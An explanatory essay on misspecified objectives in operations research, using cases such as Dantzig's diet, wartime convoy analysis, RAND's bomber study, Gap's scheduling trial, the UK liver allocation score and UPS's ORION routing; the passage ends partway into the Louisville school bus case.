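# How deployed operations research systems coped with misspecified objective functions

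## What an objective function is and how it goes wrong

Operations research, which grew out of military planning in the 1940s, uses mathematical models to choose among courses of action. Firms and public bodies now use it to decide such things as which roads a fleet of trucks should take, how many people a shop should roster on a Saturday, and what an airline should charge for a seat. Most of its models contain an objective function, the quantity the model minimizes or maximizes, such as total cost or profit. An objective function is misspecified when it ranks plans differently from how the organization using it, or the people affected by the results, would rank them.

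Analysts have complained about carelessly chosen objectives almost since operations research began. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, wrote that analysts had mostly chosen the first plausible objective that occurred to them. Charles Hitch was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956), he added that results were far more sensitive to the objective than to the choice of mathematical model, though his colleagues spent most of their debate on the model. McCarl and Spreen's textbook chapter *Toward Proper Modeling* (2020) still warns students that the first objective they write down will usually be inadequate.

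### A model for a small shop

Take a shop that needs 100 hours of staff cover next week. It can buy regular hours, which the manager fixes in advance, at 20 each. It can also buy on-call hours at 18, for which employees keep a shift free and learn only on the day whether they will work. The two unknowns, the number of regular hours *R* and the number of on-call hours *C*, are the decision variables. The model is:

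minimize 20*R* + 18*C*

subject to *R* + *C* ≥ 100, *R* ≥ 0, *C* ≥ 0

The first line is the objective function. Its coefficients, 20 and 18, are the amounts that one more regular hour and one more on-call hour add to the total. The second line lists the constraints, which are the conditions a plan must meet to be feasible. A plan with 60 regular hours and 40 on-call hours is feasible, but one with 90 regular hours and no on-call hours is not. The optimum is the feasible plan with the best value of the objective. Here it is 100 on-call hours and no regular hours, at a stated cost of 1,800.

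This is a linear program, a model whose objective and constraints are sums of the variables, each multiplied by a fixed number. *Linear Programming* (McCarl and Spreen, 2020) lists seven assumptions behind such models. The first is that the objective is the sole criterion for choosing among feasible plans, so anything the formula leaves out has no effect on the choice. Suppose each on-call hour also loses the shop 5 in sales, so that its true cost is 23.

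| Plan | Stated cost | Cost including lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| 100 regular hours | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 regular, 50 on-call | 1,900 | 2,150 |
| 100 on-call hours | 1,800 | 2,300 |

The two columns rank the plans in opposite orders. On paper the shop has saved 200, and in fact it is 300 worse off.

The plan shifts entirely to on-call hours because the amount each kind of hour adds to the total is the same for the first hour as for the hundredth. Moving an hour from regular to on-call always saves 2, so the formula gives no reason to stop before the regular hours run out. McCarl and Spreen give the general rule that the solution of a linear program has no more variables above zero than the program has constraints, not counting the requirement that variables not be negative. The shop's program has one constraint, so its solution uses only one kind of hour.

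Small changes in price usually don't change such a plan. *Introduction to Linear and Combinatorial Optimization*, lecture slides from the Berlin research institute ZIB, describes the lowest cost as the minimum over a finite list of corner plans. The plan therefore stays the same until some price crosses a threshold, then switches to another corner. For the shop, the threshold is an on-call price of 20.

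If the on-call price is 19.99, the stated saving shrinks to 1 on a wage bill of 2,000, yet the optimum is still 100 on-call hours, and the shop loses 500 in sales. A manager who drew up rosters by habit would probably have used a few on-call hours and lost a few sales. Leaving lost sales out of the objective does little damage at that scale, but optimization makes every hour in the plan an on-call hour. Some omissions don't change which plan is best. If the on-call price were 18 and each on-call hour lost only 1 in sales, the true cost would be 19 an hour, and the plan would still be right, with only the stated total wrong.

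The shop's lost sales are invented, but a study of restaurants found a similar loss. Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou (2021), in *Call to Duty*, studied 1.4 million transactions from 25 restaurants of an American chain. Giving servers their schedules at short notice, mostly two days, did not harm their productivity overall. Same-day changes cut it by 4.4%, perhaps because servers put less effort into selling extra or more expensive items. Unlike the shop's on-call shifts, these changes typically meant asking a server to stay past the end of a shift, according to *New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue*, a summary from INFORMS, the discipline's professional society. When the three researchers included the loss in a scheduling model, the best plan relied less on same-day changes, and expected profit rose by up to 1%. That gain was calculated in a case study, and no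 restaurant had yet achieved it. The finding about two days' notice is just as useful to a modeller, because penalising all late scheduling would have been a new error.

### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig, the American mathematician who devised the simplex method for solving linear programs, ran into the same problem when he tried to plan his own diet. The method's first large test, in 1947, was to find the cheapest combination of 77 foods that met nine nutritional requirements. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 person-days finding the answer, which was $39.69 a year at 1939 prices. Dantzig (1990) writes in *The Diet Problem* that he moved to RAND in the early 1950s, his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals.

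He entered data on more than 500 foods into the computer and limited himself to 1,500 calories a day. He now wanted to maximize the feeling of fullness rather than save money, because the trouble with diets was hunger. He measured fullness as the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it.

The first menu was odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water content, so every gallon counted as solid food. He decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it. The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. He stirred four into a cup of hot water, spat out the brine, and phoned his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that they didn't need one because most people had enough sense. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. The next menu included two pounds of bran,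 which his wife Anne said would put him in hospital, so he capped that too. The menu after that was almost identical, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which has much the same nutrients, in place of the bran. Anne lost patience, borrowed some good ideas from the printouts and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig wrote this account some forty years later, and as comedy, so the quantities may be unreliable, but the mechanism is sound. Each menu revealed a condition that nobody had written down because no human eater needs to be told it. His limit on bouillon cubes covered only that food, whereas a limit on salt would have covered every salty one. When he capped bran, the optimum moved to the closest substitute. He never changed the objective, although dry weight was a poor measure of fullness from the start. Hitch warned against criteria that need one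 constraint after another to keep them from giving absurd results.

### Six kinds of fault

Faults in an objective call for different repairs, so it helps to tell them apart. The shop can suffer from all of them.

| Fault | How it could arise in the shop |
|---|---|
| Missing term | On-call hours lose sales, and the objective counts only wages. |
| Poor proxy | The model minimizes complaints as a sign of bad service, and customers who walk out in silence count for nothing. |
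| Wrong coefficient | The modeller enters the average on-call wage, 18, but the extra hours go to senior staff who earn 21. |
| Wrong or missing constraint | Someone must be able to work the till at all times, and the model treats all hours as alike. |
| Too narrow a scope | The shop saves on wages while the warehouse pays drivers to wait for someone to unload. |
| Changed behaviour | Employees on call take second jobs and stop answering the telephone. |

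A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what is wanted, and in a sense every objective is one. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, argued that no firm can trace a decision to its final effect on profit, so analysts always use a proxy that they hope will favour the same decisions. Poor and tolerable proxies differ in what happens when someone optimizes them. Hitch imagined a navy maximizing a proposed measure for its escorts, the probability of keeping enemy submarines from penetrating the screen of warships around a convoy. The navy would probably score best by keeping all its ships in harbour. If that were forbidden, the measure would favour very dense screens, which means few screens and perhaps too little shipping across the Atlantic. The measure did not account for the purpose of having escorts, which was to move cargo.

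Wrong coefficients are harder to spot because the plan may look sensible. McCarl and Spreen give an example in which a firm can sell up to 10 units at 3 each and produce up to 15 at a cost of 2 each, but the modeller enters the cost as income by mistake. If a constraint requires sales to equal production, the model's optimal plan is to make and sell 10 units. This is the right plan, so the error shows only in the profit, which is reported as 50 instead of 10. If the constraint requires only that sales not exceed production, the model's optimal plan is to make 15 units and sell 10, which is obviously wrong. McCarl and Spreen therefore advise writing each constraint in the weakest form that is adequate. If a coefficient is uncertain rather than wrong, robust optimization offers some protection by choosing the plan that does best in the worst case within a stated range.

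Constraints should be checked at least as carefully as the objective, because a solver, the program that computes the optimum, first looks for a feasible plan and only then for a good one. In another of McCarl and Spreen's examples, a processor cuts up 1,500 chickens weighing a total of 4,500 pounds. Giblets make up a twentieth of each bird. If the modeller writes one constraint for all the parts together instead of one for each part, the model produces a plan to sell 90,000 pounds of giblets.

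Adding a constraint can also hide a fault elsewhere in the model. Farm models often recommend planting far too much of one crop, and modellers respond by limiting how far the plan may depart from usual practice. According to McCarl and Spreen, the real defect is often that the model ignores the season in which labour is available. The limit then makes the plan believable without correcting the defect. If the shop similarly capped on-call hours at 30, its true cost would fall from 2,300 to 2,090, still 90 more than under the plan that a corrected coefficient would give. Other aims do belong among the constraints or targets. Satisficing, for example, accepts any plan that reaches set targets, and goal programming minimizes the shortfalls from several targets.

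An objective can be right for one department and wrong for the firm. McKean's example is a delivery department that looks for the cheapest way to get parts to customers within 48 hours. Running its own trucks might let the firm put new plants in cheaper places, or it might leave other goods travelling in half-empty railway wagons. Neither effect shows up in the department's accounts. Adding terms to the department's model helps only if someone who can see the whole firm knows which terms to add.

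Unlike a missing term, changed behaviour can't be corrected with a fixed number. If each on-call hour always lost the shop 5 in sales, the shop could write 23 in place of 18. But the loss may depend on the plan, since staff might accept ten on-call hours a week but look for other work at a hundred. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) found signs of this at the clothing retailer Gap. Retail scheduling software usually forecasts demand from sales or customer traffic in the same week of the previous year, converts the forecast into hours of labour, and assigns those hours to staff according to their availability. Part-timers with short and uncertain hours took on other commitments, and 49% of them held a second job. Their low availability then became an input to the next schedule. The researchers thought a similar loop affected sales,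 with thin staffing reducing them and the lower figures setting the following year's hours.

A randomized trial at 28 Gap stores suggests that the usual calculation left out something of value. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan et al., 2022) reports that a package of steadier scheduling practices raised sales by 3.3% while labour fell by 1.8%. The trial could not measure the cost of on-call shifts, because Gap had abolished them in all its American stores the month before the trial began.

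### Bad data and solver errors

Two other kinds of failure produce bad plans from a sound objective. One is bad data, where the modeller has asked for the right quantity but the records are wrong. This can be hard to distinguish from a wrong coefficient in the objective, and a practical test is whether perfect records would fix the problem. If Dantzig's source had listed vinegar's water content correctly, the computed diet would not have included 500 gallons of vinegar, but it would still have included 200 bouillon cubes.

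A solver error means the plan is not the optimum of the model as written. This can happen when the numbers in a model make the calculation unstable. *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, a guide from the commercial solver maker Gurobi, describes a measure called the condition number. When it is 10 to the power *k*, the answer may lose up to *k* digits of accuracy. Rescaling the model often helps, and a second solver or a direct check of the constraints can expose the error. Neither check would find an error in the shop's plan of 100 on-call hours, because that plan is the cheapest under the stated prices.

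In the diet problem, leaving out taste, variety and custom changed the cost far more than solving inexactly did. The economist George Stigler, who first posed the problem, had no exact method and reached $39.93 by trial and reasoning, 24 cents above the true minimum found in 1947. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) recounts that Stigler also compared his result with the low-cost diets that professional dieticians recommended, which cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste, variety and custom.

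## Choosing the measure of success

Stigler calculated his diet to find out how little adequate nutrition could cost, not for anyone to eat, so he could leave out taste. Dantzig planned to eat the diet he calculated, and the same omission spoiled it. It therefore makes sense to establish what decision a measure will be used for before asking whether the measure is a good one. It also helps to ask who bears the losses it leaves out, and whether a better score would bring about the result it stands for. Organizations with excellent mathematicians have skipped these questions, although none requires advanced mathematics.

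### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the Second World War, air attacks badly damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and Britain began fitting some merchant ships with anti-aircraft guns. The guns were expensive and also needed elsewhere. Their crews had little training and shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4% of attacks. For nearly a year, one side argued that the guns were not worth installing, while the other argued that they made the sailors feel safer. According to *OR in the Atlantic*, on the naval history site Naval Gazing, the analysts then realized that they had been measuring the wrong thing.

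Britain had put anti-aircraft guns on the ships to protect them, so the analysts compared ships that fired at their attackers with ships that had no gun or did not use it. In low-level attacks, aircraft sank about 25% of the ships that did not fire and about 10% of those that did. Gunfire spoiled the pilots' aim even when it missed them. Records of dive-bombing attacks showed the same pattern. In a hundred attacks, the guns brought down about four aircraft and saved about fifteen ships, which settled the argument in favour of the guns.

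The ships that fired were not chosen at random. A crew that never opened fire may have been taken by surprise, and a surprised ship is easier to hit whether or not it has a gun, which could explain some of the difference between 25% and 10%. Still, a rough estimate of ships saved was more useful for this decision than an exact count of aircraft shot down.

Another drawback of counting kills is that the count falls when the enemy gives up. Allied aircraft patrolled the Strait of Gibraltar with magnetic detectors that could sense a submerged submarine. In the first two months they made two contacts that led to sinkings, and a third soon after. German submarines then stayed out of the strait for more than six months. A commander who judged the patrol by submarines sunk per flying hour would have thought it was getting worse and might have sent the aircraft elsewhere.

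The US Navy's electric torpedo improved one measure without improving the result. The older steam torpedoes left a visible wake, which could warn the target and lead its escorts back to the submarine. The electric torpedo left no wake, but it ran at 29 knots instead of 46. Analysts later compared attacks made with the two types over a four-month period. Against merchant ships, salvos of steam torpedoes succeeded 14% more often. Escorts of merchant convoys counterattacked as often and as accurately against either type. The analysts estimated that arming every American submarine with only electric torpedoes in 1944 would have sunk about 100 fewer Japanese merchant ships and probably saved no American submarines. They recommended reserving the electric torpedo for large warships, against which it did better.

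Even with the right measure, the benefit has to be weighed against cost. Merchant ships also carried nets, swung out on booms, to stop torpedoes, but unlike the guns, the nets were not worth their cost. They covered three quarters of the ship and stopped 59% of the torpedoes that struck them, given the mix of types the Germans fired, so in theory they gave 44% protection. Enemy submarines torpedoed 25 of the ships fitted with nets, and ten of those are known to have had the nets out at the time. The analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three to four ships with their cargoes. Fitting nets to 590 ships had cost about twice the value of the ships and cargoes saved, before counting maintenance and the fuel and time lost to slower sailing.

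When several uses compete for the same equipment, a common unit helps to compare them. In late 1942 British aircraft could escort convoys, patrol the Bay of Biscay for submarines in transit, or bomb submarine bases. Analysts compared these uses by estimating how many merchant ships each saved. Counting submarines sunk would have missed the value of bombing the bases, which sank no submarines but delayed their repair. About 1,100 bombing flights reduced the time German submarines spent at sea by about 15 submarine-months. A submarine on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships.

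| Use of 100 flights | Merchant ships saved |
|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under threat | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys | about 3 |
| Bombing submarine bases | about 1 |

The enemy threatened convoys only about a tenth of the time. Escort is by far the best use of an aircraft if the planner knows which convoys are in danger. Otherwise, patrolling the bay is slightly better.

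### RAND's bomber study

After the war, analysts began applying such methods to weapons that did not yet exist, so they had no record of past attacks with which to correct a bad measure. In the late 1940s the mathematician Edwin Paxson led a RAND study of the US Air Force's next long-range bomber. He called the approach systems analysis, and the name lasted. His team compared whole bombing forces, including aircraft, bombs and tactics, by the cost of doing a given amount of damage to the Soviet Union. The team was short of cost data, and RAND brought in economists.

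The analysts measured cost in money and put no value on the lives of the crews. By that measure, the best choice was a large fleet of cheap turboprop aircraft, which were slower than jets and easier to shoot down but would be too numerous for the defences to stop. Air Force officers, many of whom had flown bombers themselves, disliked the result intensely. They also wanted jets for other reasons, so their anger alone does not prove the analysis wrong, but they were right that it failed to account for the crews' lives.

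Analysts often leave out a loss like this because nobody can agree on a price for it. In a cost comparison, though, leaving it out has the same effect as setting the price at zero. One way round the difficulty is to work out the price at which the ranking would change. Suppose two fleets would do equal damage (the figures here are invented):

| | Slow fleet | Fast fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 300 | 100 |
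| Cost of fleet | $300 million | $400 million |
| Share of aircraft lost | 60% | 20% |
| Crew per aircraft | 10 | 5 |
| Crew members lost | 1,800 | 100 |

The slow fleet saves $100 million but loses 1,700 more people, so it is the better choice only for someone who values a crew member at less than about $59,000. The analyst does not have to say what a life is worth, and the general who chooses the fleet can see what value the choice implies. An air force that has lost 60% of its crews is also in no state to fight the next campaign, and a measure that covers only the first campaign leaves this out.

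Hitch, who headed RAND's economics department, addressed the general problem in his 1953 paper on sub-optimization, which means finding the best plan for one part of an organization by that part's own measure. He described analysts who tried several criteria and then compromised among the results, or let a commander do so. He thought this habit little better than taking the first plausible criterion. A compromise can't account for something that all the criteria leave out. Averaging damage per dollar with damage per bomb, for instance, would still have put no value on the crews.

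Hitch asked how a criterion used at a low level relates to the aims of the level above. Cost per unit of damage is a low-level criterion for a bomber, while the Air Force's aims were to deter a war, or to win one and have forces left at the end. The criterion is sound to the extent that a bomber that does better on it also serves those aims better. A fleet that does well on it by losing many of its crews may not. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, a follow-up in the same journal that year, applies the standard tools of economics to military choices. It quotes Hitch's remark that economic theory was the only discipline he knew to have explored the relation between lower and higher levels. An economist would count the cost of a crew as the value of whatever else that crew could have done, which is much more than its pay.

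Analysts applying Hitch's test had to rely on argument, because nobody could measure how much a given bomber would deter a war. Businesses can often run a trial instead.

### Payroll and lost sales

A shop manager knows the exact payroll every week but has no record of the customers who left because nobody was free to serve them. A manager who has to cut something will tend to cut staff hours, since the saving shows up at once and nobody may ever trace the loss to the cut. The invented shop with on-call shifts went wrong in this way.

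Past records are a poor guide to the size of the loss. Stores schedule more staff in the weeks when they expect more customers, so high staffing and high sales go together even if the extra staff sell nothing. Measuring how staffing practices affect sales requires changing them in some stores and not in other, similar stores.

In the Gap experiment, researchers randomly assigned 19 of 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago to a package of new practices, which Williams and colleagues called stable scheduling, and left the other nine as they were. Managers in the 19 stores fixed the start and end times of shifts and gave staff the same shifts from week to week. They offered a core group of part-timers a more dependable number of hours. Staff could swap shifts by phone app, and some stores got extra staff at times when the researchers thought understaffing was losing sales.

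UChicago News' *Stable scheduling increases sales and employee productivity, study finds* gave the first results in 2018, with median sales up 7% and labour productivity up 5%. The later journal article reports a smaller rise in sales, the 3.3% already mentioned, which combines with the 1.8% fall in labour to give a 5.1% gain in productivity (sales per hour worked). The later estimate is safer to use. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, a summary from a Washington research institute, attributes the gain to greater effort and less lateness.

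A payroll measure would capture little of this benefit, as an example with invented but plausible figures shows. A store has sales of $1 million, a payroll of $150,000 and a gross margin of 40%. A 1.8% cut in labour saves it $2,700, and a 3.3% rise in sales adds $13,200 in gross profit. A manager judged on payroll would get credit only for the labour saving, about a sixth of the total benefit. The manager would also have to turn down extra staff at busy times, however many sales they brought in, because the measure includes only their cost.

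The trial was limited by having only nine comparison stores and by the fact that all 28 stores had agreed to take part. Because the practices were introduced together, we don't know how much each contributed, and a scheduler could not take a penalty for unstable shifts directly from the results.

Gap was slow to act on the findings. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that the company had gained nearly $3 million in extra revenue from the stores in the study but had not committed to stable scheduling.

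### The UK liver score

There are fewer donated livers than patients who need them, so any rule for allocating them has to rank patients. Until 2018 the UK offered each liver to a transplant centre, mostly by region, and the centre chose the patient. On 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the service, changed how it allocates livers from donors who have suffered brain death. A computer now ranks most adults on the national list by a Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient at the top gets the offer. Centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

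The score is a difference between two predictions:

score = expected days of life with this liver − expected days of life without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years, or 1,826 days, so nobody can score more than 1,826. A patient who would live another forty years with a new liver gets no credit for the last thirty-five.

Researchers in Edinburgh modelled scores from the records of 1,808 patients ill enough to qualify for a transplant and found that a measure of years gained favoured older patients, though one might expect it to favour the young. The two age groups they compared were equally ill by the earlier measure of severity.

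| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

These are medians, so the columns don't subtract exactly. Three quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, and three quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116.

Predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same in both columns, because most people of either age live through most of the five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that if this prediction hardly varies, only predicted survival without a transplant affects the ranking, and the score becomes mainly a measure of how soon a patient would die without one. The service had adopted the score to take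 account of benefit as well as need.

The time limit can change which patient gains more from a transplant. In another invented example, a younger patient would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and an older patient would live 0.7 years without one and 12 with one. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 27.6 years and the older one 11.3. Within the first five years, the younger patient gains only 2.6 years and the older one 4.3.

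The developers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. That was understandable, but it meant that every later year counted for nothing. During the official consultation in 2015, a patient group warned that the cap would understate what younger people stood to gain, and that the new scheme did not recognize how many more years a younger person loses by dying. The service went ahead with the cap. A longer horizon would not fix the separate problems with predicting survival without a transplant. Doctors tend to transplant the sickest patients first, who then drop out of the waiting-list records, and this can make the illness look less deadly than it is.

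The best-known published criticism concerned a different fault. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), a letter to the *Lancet*, showed that the model predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with liver cancer than for the same patient without it. For about the first three years, excluding the suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happened because the developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, two groups that may have differed in other ways. Nobody could see the anomaly by inspecting either model alone, and it appeared only when someone changed a single patient's diagnosis and kept everything else the same. That check is easy to run and would be worth doing on any scoring formula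 before launch.

The service had replaced the score's coefficients in October 2022, before the letter appeared. In May 2023 it also set the coefficient for whether a patient was in hospital to zero. Neither change altered the five-year limit.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), clinicians in Leeds and London, answered the letter in the *Lancet* that July with *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. One of them belonged to the core group of the service's liver advisory committee. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' article, they argued that younger people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that deaths on the waiting list had fallen under the new score. The service's own study, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor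 and colleagues, 2024), also found fewer deaths on the list, as well as better survival from the time of listing.

Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, depending on the year. Some of the improvement may also come from the move to a national list, which would have helped under almost any score. So the defence holds for the early years at least. But a score that ranks people by how soon they would die ought to reduce deaths on the list, and that reduction doesn't show that livers go to those who would gain the most years. On that question, the critics have the better argument.

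Neither side's calculation includes what the wait is like for patients. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organizations, describes one patient whose itching made sleep almost impossible and a job out of the question, and another who had made plans for suicide after two years on the list. Illness of this kind can last for years without making death likely soon, so it earns few points. The service does set aside a tenth of the livers that reach this stage for patients with unusual conditions, including some whose main problem is symptoms, but the score has no term for suffering. Adding one would require care to move up patients whose misery a transplant would cure without using a general quality-of-life rating, which could move disabled people down the list.

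A committee appointed by the service reviewed the scheme in 2025. In its draft, the committee recommended a score based on need, possibly including quality of life, and said that age should not be included without adjustment. It also proposed an appeals process and a calculator people could use to work out a patient's score. PSC Support, a charity representing people with a bile duct disease often diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties, welcomed most of this in its *NLOS* response, published that September. But the charity was worried about the pace, because changes the service had agreed to more than five years earlier were still not in place.

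In the December 2025 *Medical Director Bulletin*, Derek Manas, the service's medical director for transplantation, announced that the review was complete. He named Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, as joint leader of the review's implementation. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes a scheme in which the Transplant Benefit Score determines who is offered a liver.

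## Trying plans in the field before launch

An organization can test delivery routes and bus timetables directly by having someone carry out the plan before it depends on them. It can't try out a rule for allocating livers for a week to see whether it works, because the results take years to appear and the patients who lose out may die.

Analysts run the model on the actual customers or passengers for a particular day and ask people who know the job to carry out the plan. Whenever those people can't or won't follow it, someone writes down why. The analysts sort the reasons into faults in the model, faults in the data, such as a map with a house on the wrong street, and clashes with existing practice. When the plan clashes with existing practice, the plan may be better, and copying the practice into the model would then cancel the saving. The analysts then revise the model, the data or the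 practice, and repeat the test on other days.

### ORION's first version

UPS, the parcel company, field-tested two versions of ORION, the software that sets the order of its American drivers' deliveries. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes both. All five authors worked for UPS and wrote the paper for a professional award, which UPS won, so their account of the failure deserves more trust than their account of the savings.

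Since the 1970s, UPS engineers had drawn up a base route for each small area, a fixed path covering every street. They designed it to reach businesses early and avoid traffic. A base route had enough work for three to five vans, and each driver took part of it. Loaders put parcels on the shelves in base-route order. Drivers skipped streets that had no parcels that day and made their own adjustments. A typical driver made 140 to 160 stops a day.

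ORION's developers left the assignment of parcels to vans alone and tried to improve the order of the stops. Their first version looked for the cheapest route that reached every customer and met any promised times. UPS knows the full list of stops only once the van is loaded, and the driver leaves straight afterwards, so the developers used a heuristic, a fast method that finds a good route but not necessarily the best one. Laboratory tests suggested that this version would save money.

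A team of industrial engineers, analysts and delivery managers then tested it on the road. A tablet computer downloaded the stops from an actual route and optimized their order, and the team drove that order in a car to see whether a driver could follow it and keep every promised time. After each simulated delivery, the tablet recalculated the remaining arrival times. If traffic had made a promised time impossible, it produced a new route. After several months of tests and improvements, the team concluded that drivers could not use the routes. UPS halted the tests and set a 12-month deadline to prove the idea or close the project.

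The team grouped the problems under software, data, and existing methods and measures.

| Problem | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The order of stops varied from day to day | Model | Limits on each customer's place in the order |
| Drivers had to search the van for parcels | Model | The same limits, because loaders follow the base route |
| Businesses got deliveries near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting from them | Model | The same limits, because the base route serves businesses early |
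| Addresses, distances and travel times differed from the map | Data | Map corrections, later using GPS records |
| Some performance measures worked against ORION's aims | Existing practice | Changes to some business practices |

When drivers spend time searching for parcels, UPS pays wages that the model was supposed to save. Suppose, for illustration, that a badly ordered van adds 20 seconds at each of 140 stops, making the day 47 minutes longer. In a 2016 Transport Topics article, *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Jack Levis, one of the project's leaders, said that cutting a mile per driver per day was worth $50 million a year to UPS and cutting a minute was worth $14.6 million. At those values, the new route would have to be about 14 miles shorter to break even.

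### What makes a good route

After about a century of deliveries, UPS had many guidelines but few written rules for what made a route good. Everyone agreed that routes should be consistent, but nobody could define consistency precisely. The analysts treated the job as a mathematical routing problem, while the industrial engineers judged the results by current UPS methods. The work stalled after heated arguments.

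The team started making progress again by building routes by hand. They took one route from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, corrected its map, and recorded its deliveries over several days. They then built several routes for each day using a computer game in which one of them played against the algorithm. The player chose the next customer, the computer arranged the remaining stops as cheaply as it could, and the screen showed the total cost. The player could undo a choice and try another. If a driver's usual order cost more than the alternative, someone had to explain what benefit justified the extra cost. The team spent months on this one route before adding a few more, and concluded that the model needed to take account of the base route.

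UPS did this by giving each customer an earliest and a latest preferred position in the order of stops. It took the first values from its delivery history, an early and simple case of learning from the routes that drivers had driven. A customer might come third on a quiet day and tenth on a busy one, because the number of stops before that address varies. The limits are soft constraints, so a route may break them at a penalty. The revised model is:

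minimize travel cost + waiting cost + penalties for lateness + penalties for position

subject, for each customer, to

position + *e* ≥ earliest preferred position

position − *l* ≤ latest preferred position

Here *e* and *l* are how many places too early or too late the delivery comes in the order, and neither can be negative. If the customer's limits are 3 and 10 and the delivery comes fourteenth, *l* is 4. If the penalty were, say, 50 cents a place, that would add $2 to the cost, so the model would put the customer fourteenth only if doing so saved more than $2 elsewhere. Planners can adjust the limits, for instance to keep an overfull Christmas van close to the base route. UPS keeps the details of its algorithm secret, so outsiders can't judge whether its penalties are the right size.

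Further tests showed that the cheapest route often zigzagged across busy streets, whereas UPS trained its drivers to serve one side and then the other for safety. To discourage unsafe crossings and left turns without forbidding them, the team added a penalty to the cost of travelling between two stops if the trip involved either one. In America, a left turn means crossing oncoming traffic.

In October 2007, after about ten months of this work, the team took the vice president for industrial engineering on a demonstration ride. He stopped the ride halfway and asked whether UPS had spent years telling its drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it. To some extent it had. On average, ORION adjusted the base route better than drivers did, mainly by avoiding second visits to the same neighbourhood. In one example it saved 30 miles. If the team had treated every objection from the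 first test as a fault in the model, it would have reproduced the old routes and their waste.

### From 21 drivers to 55,000

A route that works in a demonstration may still cause trouble for the vans around it. In 2008 UPS therefore put every route at one depot in York, Pennsylvania, on its new system, ORION, so that a gain on one route could not hide a loss on another. The depot had about 20 drivers, and its overall results did not improve until a larger team had corrected the data and maps and trained the staff. UPS repeated the test at two similar depots in 2009. Senior managers doubted that anyone but planning experts could install the system, so UPS trained a team from varied operational jobs and sent it to eight more depots. The number of drivers using ORION rose from 21 in 2008 to 268 in 2010, 7,150 in 2013 and 55,000 in 2016.

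Before a depot could start, it had to update its time-and-motion records and check its base routes. Every driver first took two simulated rides. The installation team could leave only after the depot had shown a set level of improvement for at least two weeks. UPS initially estimated that preparing a single route would take 17 working days, much of it spent on maps, and some managers thought the job was impossible. Better tools cut the preparation time to six days.

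UPS said ORION cost $295 million to develop and install. By December 2015 it reported total savings of $320 million, and it expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver was using the system. A finance group with no stake in the project verified the figures. They are at least consistent with one another, since the expected cut of 100 million miles a year comes to about seven miles per driver per working day. At Levis's value of a mile, that is worth about $364 million. But all these numbers come from UPS, and they include gains from better maps and records, some of which UPS might have made without a new algorithm. Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers can still beat ORION and that a small percentage of drivers and managers dislike it.

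### Louisville's school buses

Jefferson County Public Schools, which includes Louisville, Kentucky, introduced redesigned bus routes on 9 August 2023, the first day of the school year. Schreiner, Lovan and Loller (2023), in *Kentucky school district's bus route meltdown draws public outrage, calls for change*, reported that one father's two young daughters waited for a morning bus that never came. Their afternoon bus was almost two hours late, and they got home at 9:15 p.m. The district cancelled the next two days of classes.

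The district had a severe shortage of drivers. It had finished the previous year with 731 routes and expected to start the new one with about 550 drivers. It also estimated that a new school-choice plan would require 100 to 125 more routes. The district hired AlphaRoute, a Massachusetts company, to design new start times and routes that would let each bus make more runs. AlphaRoute's July plan used 567 buses.

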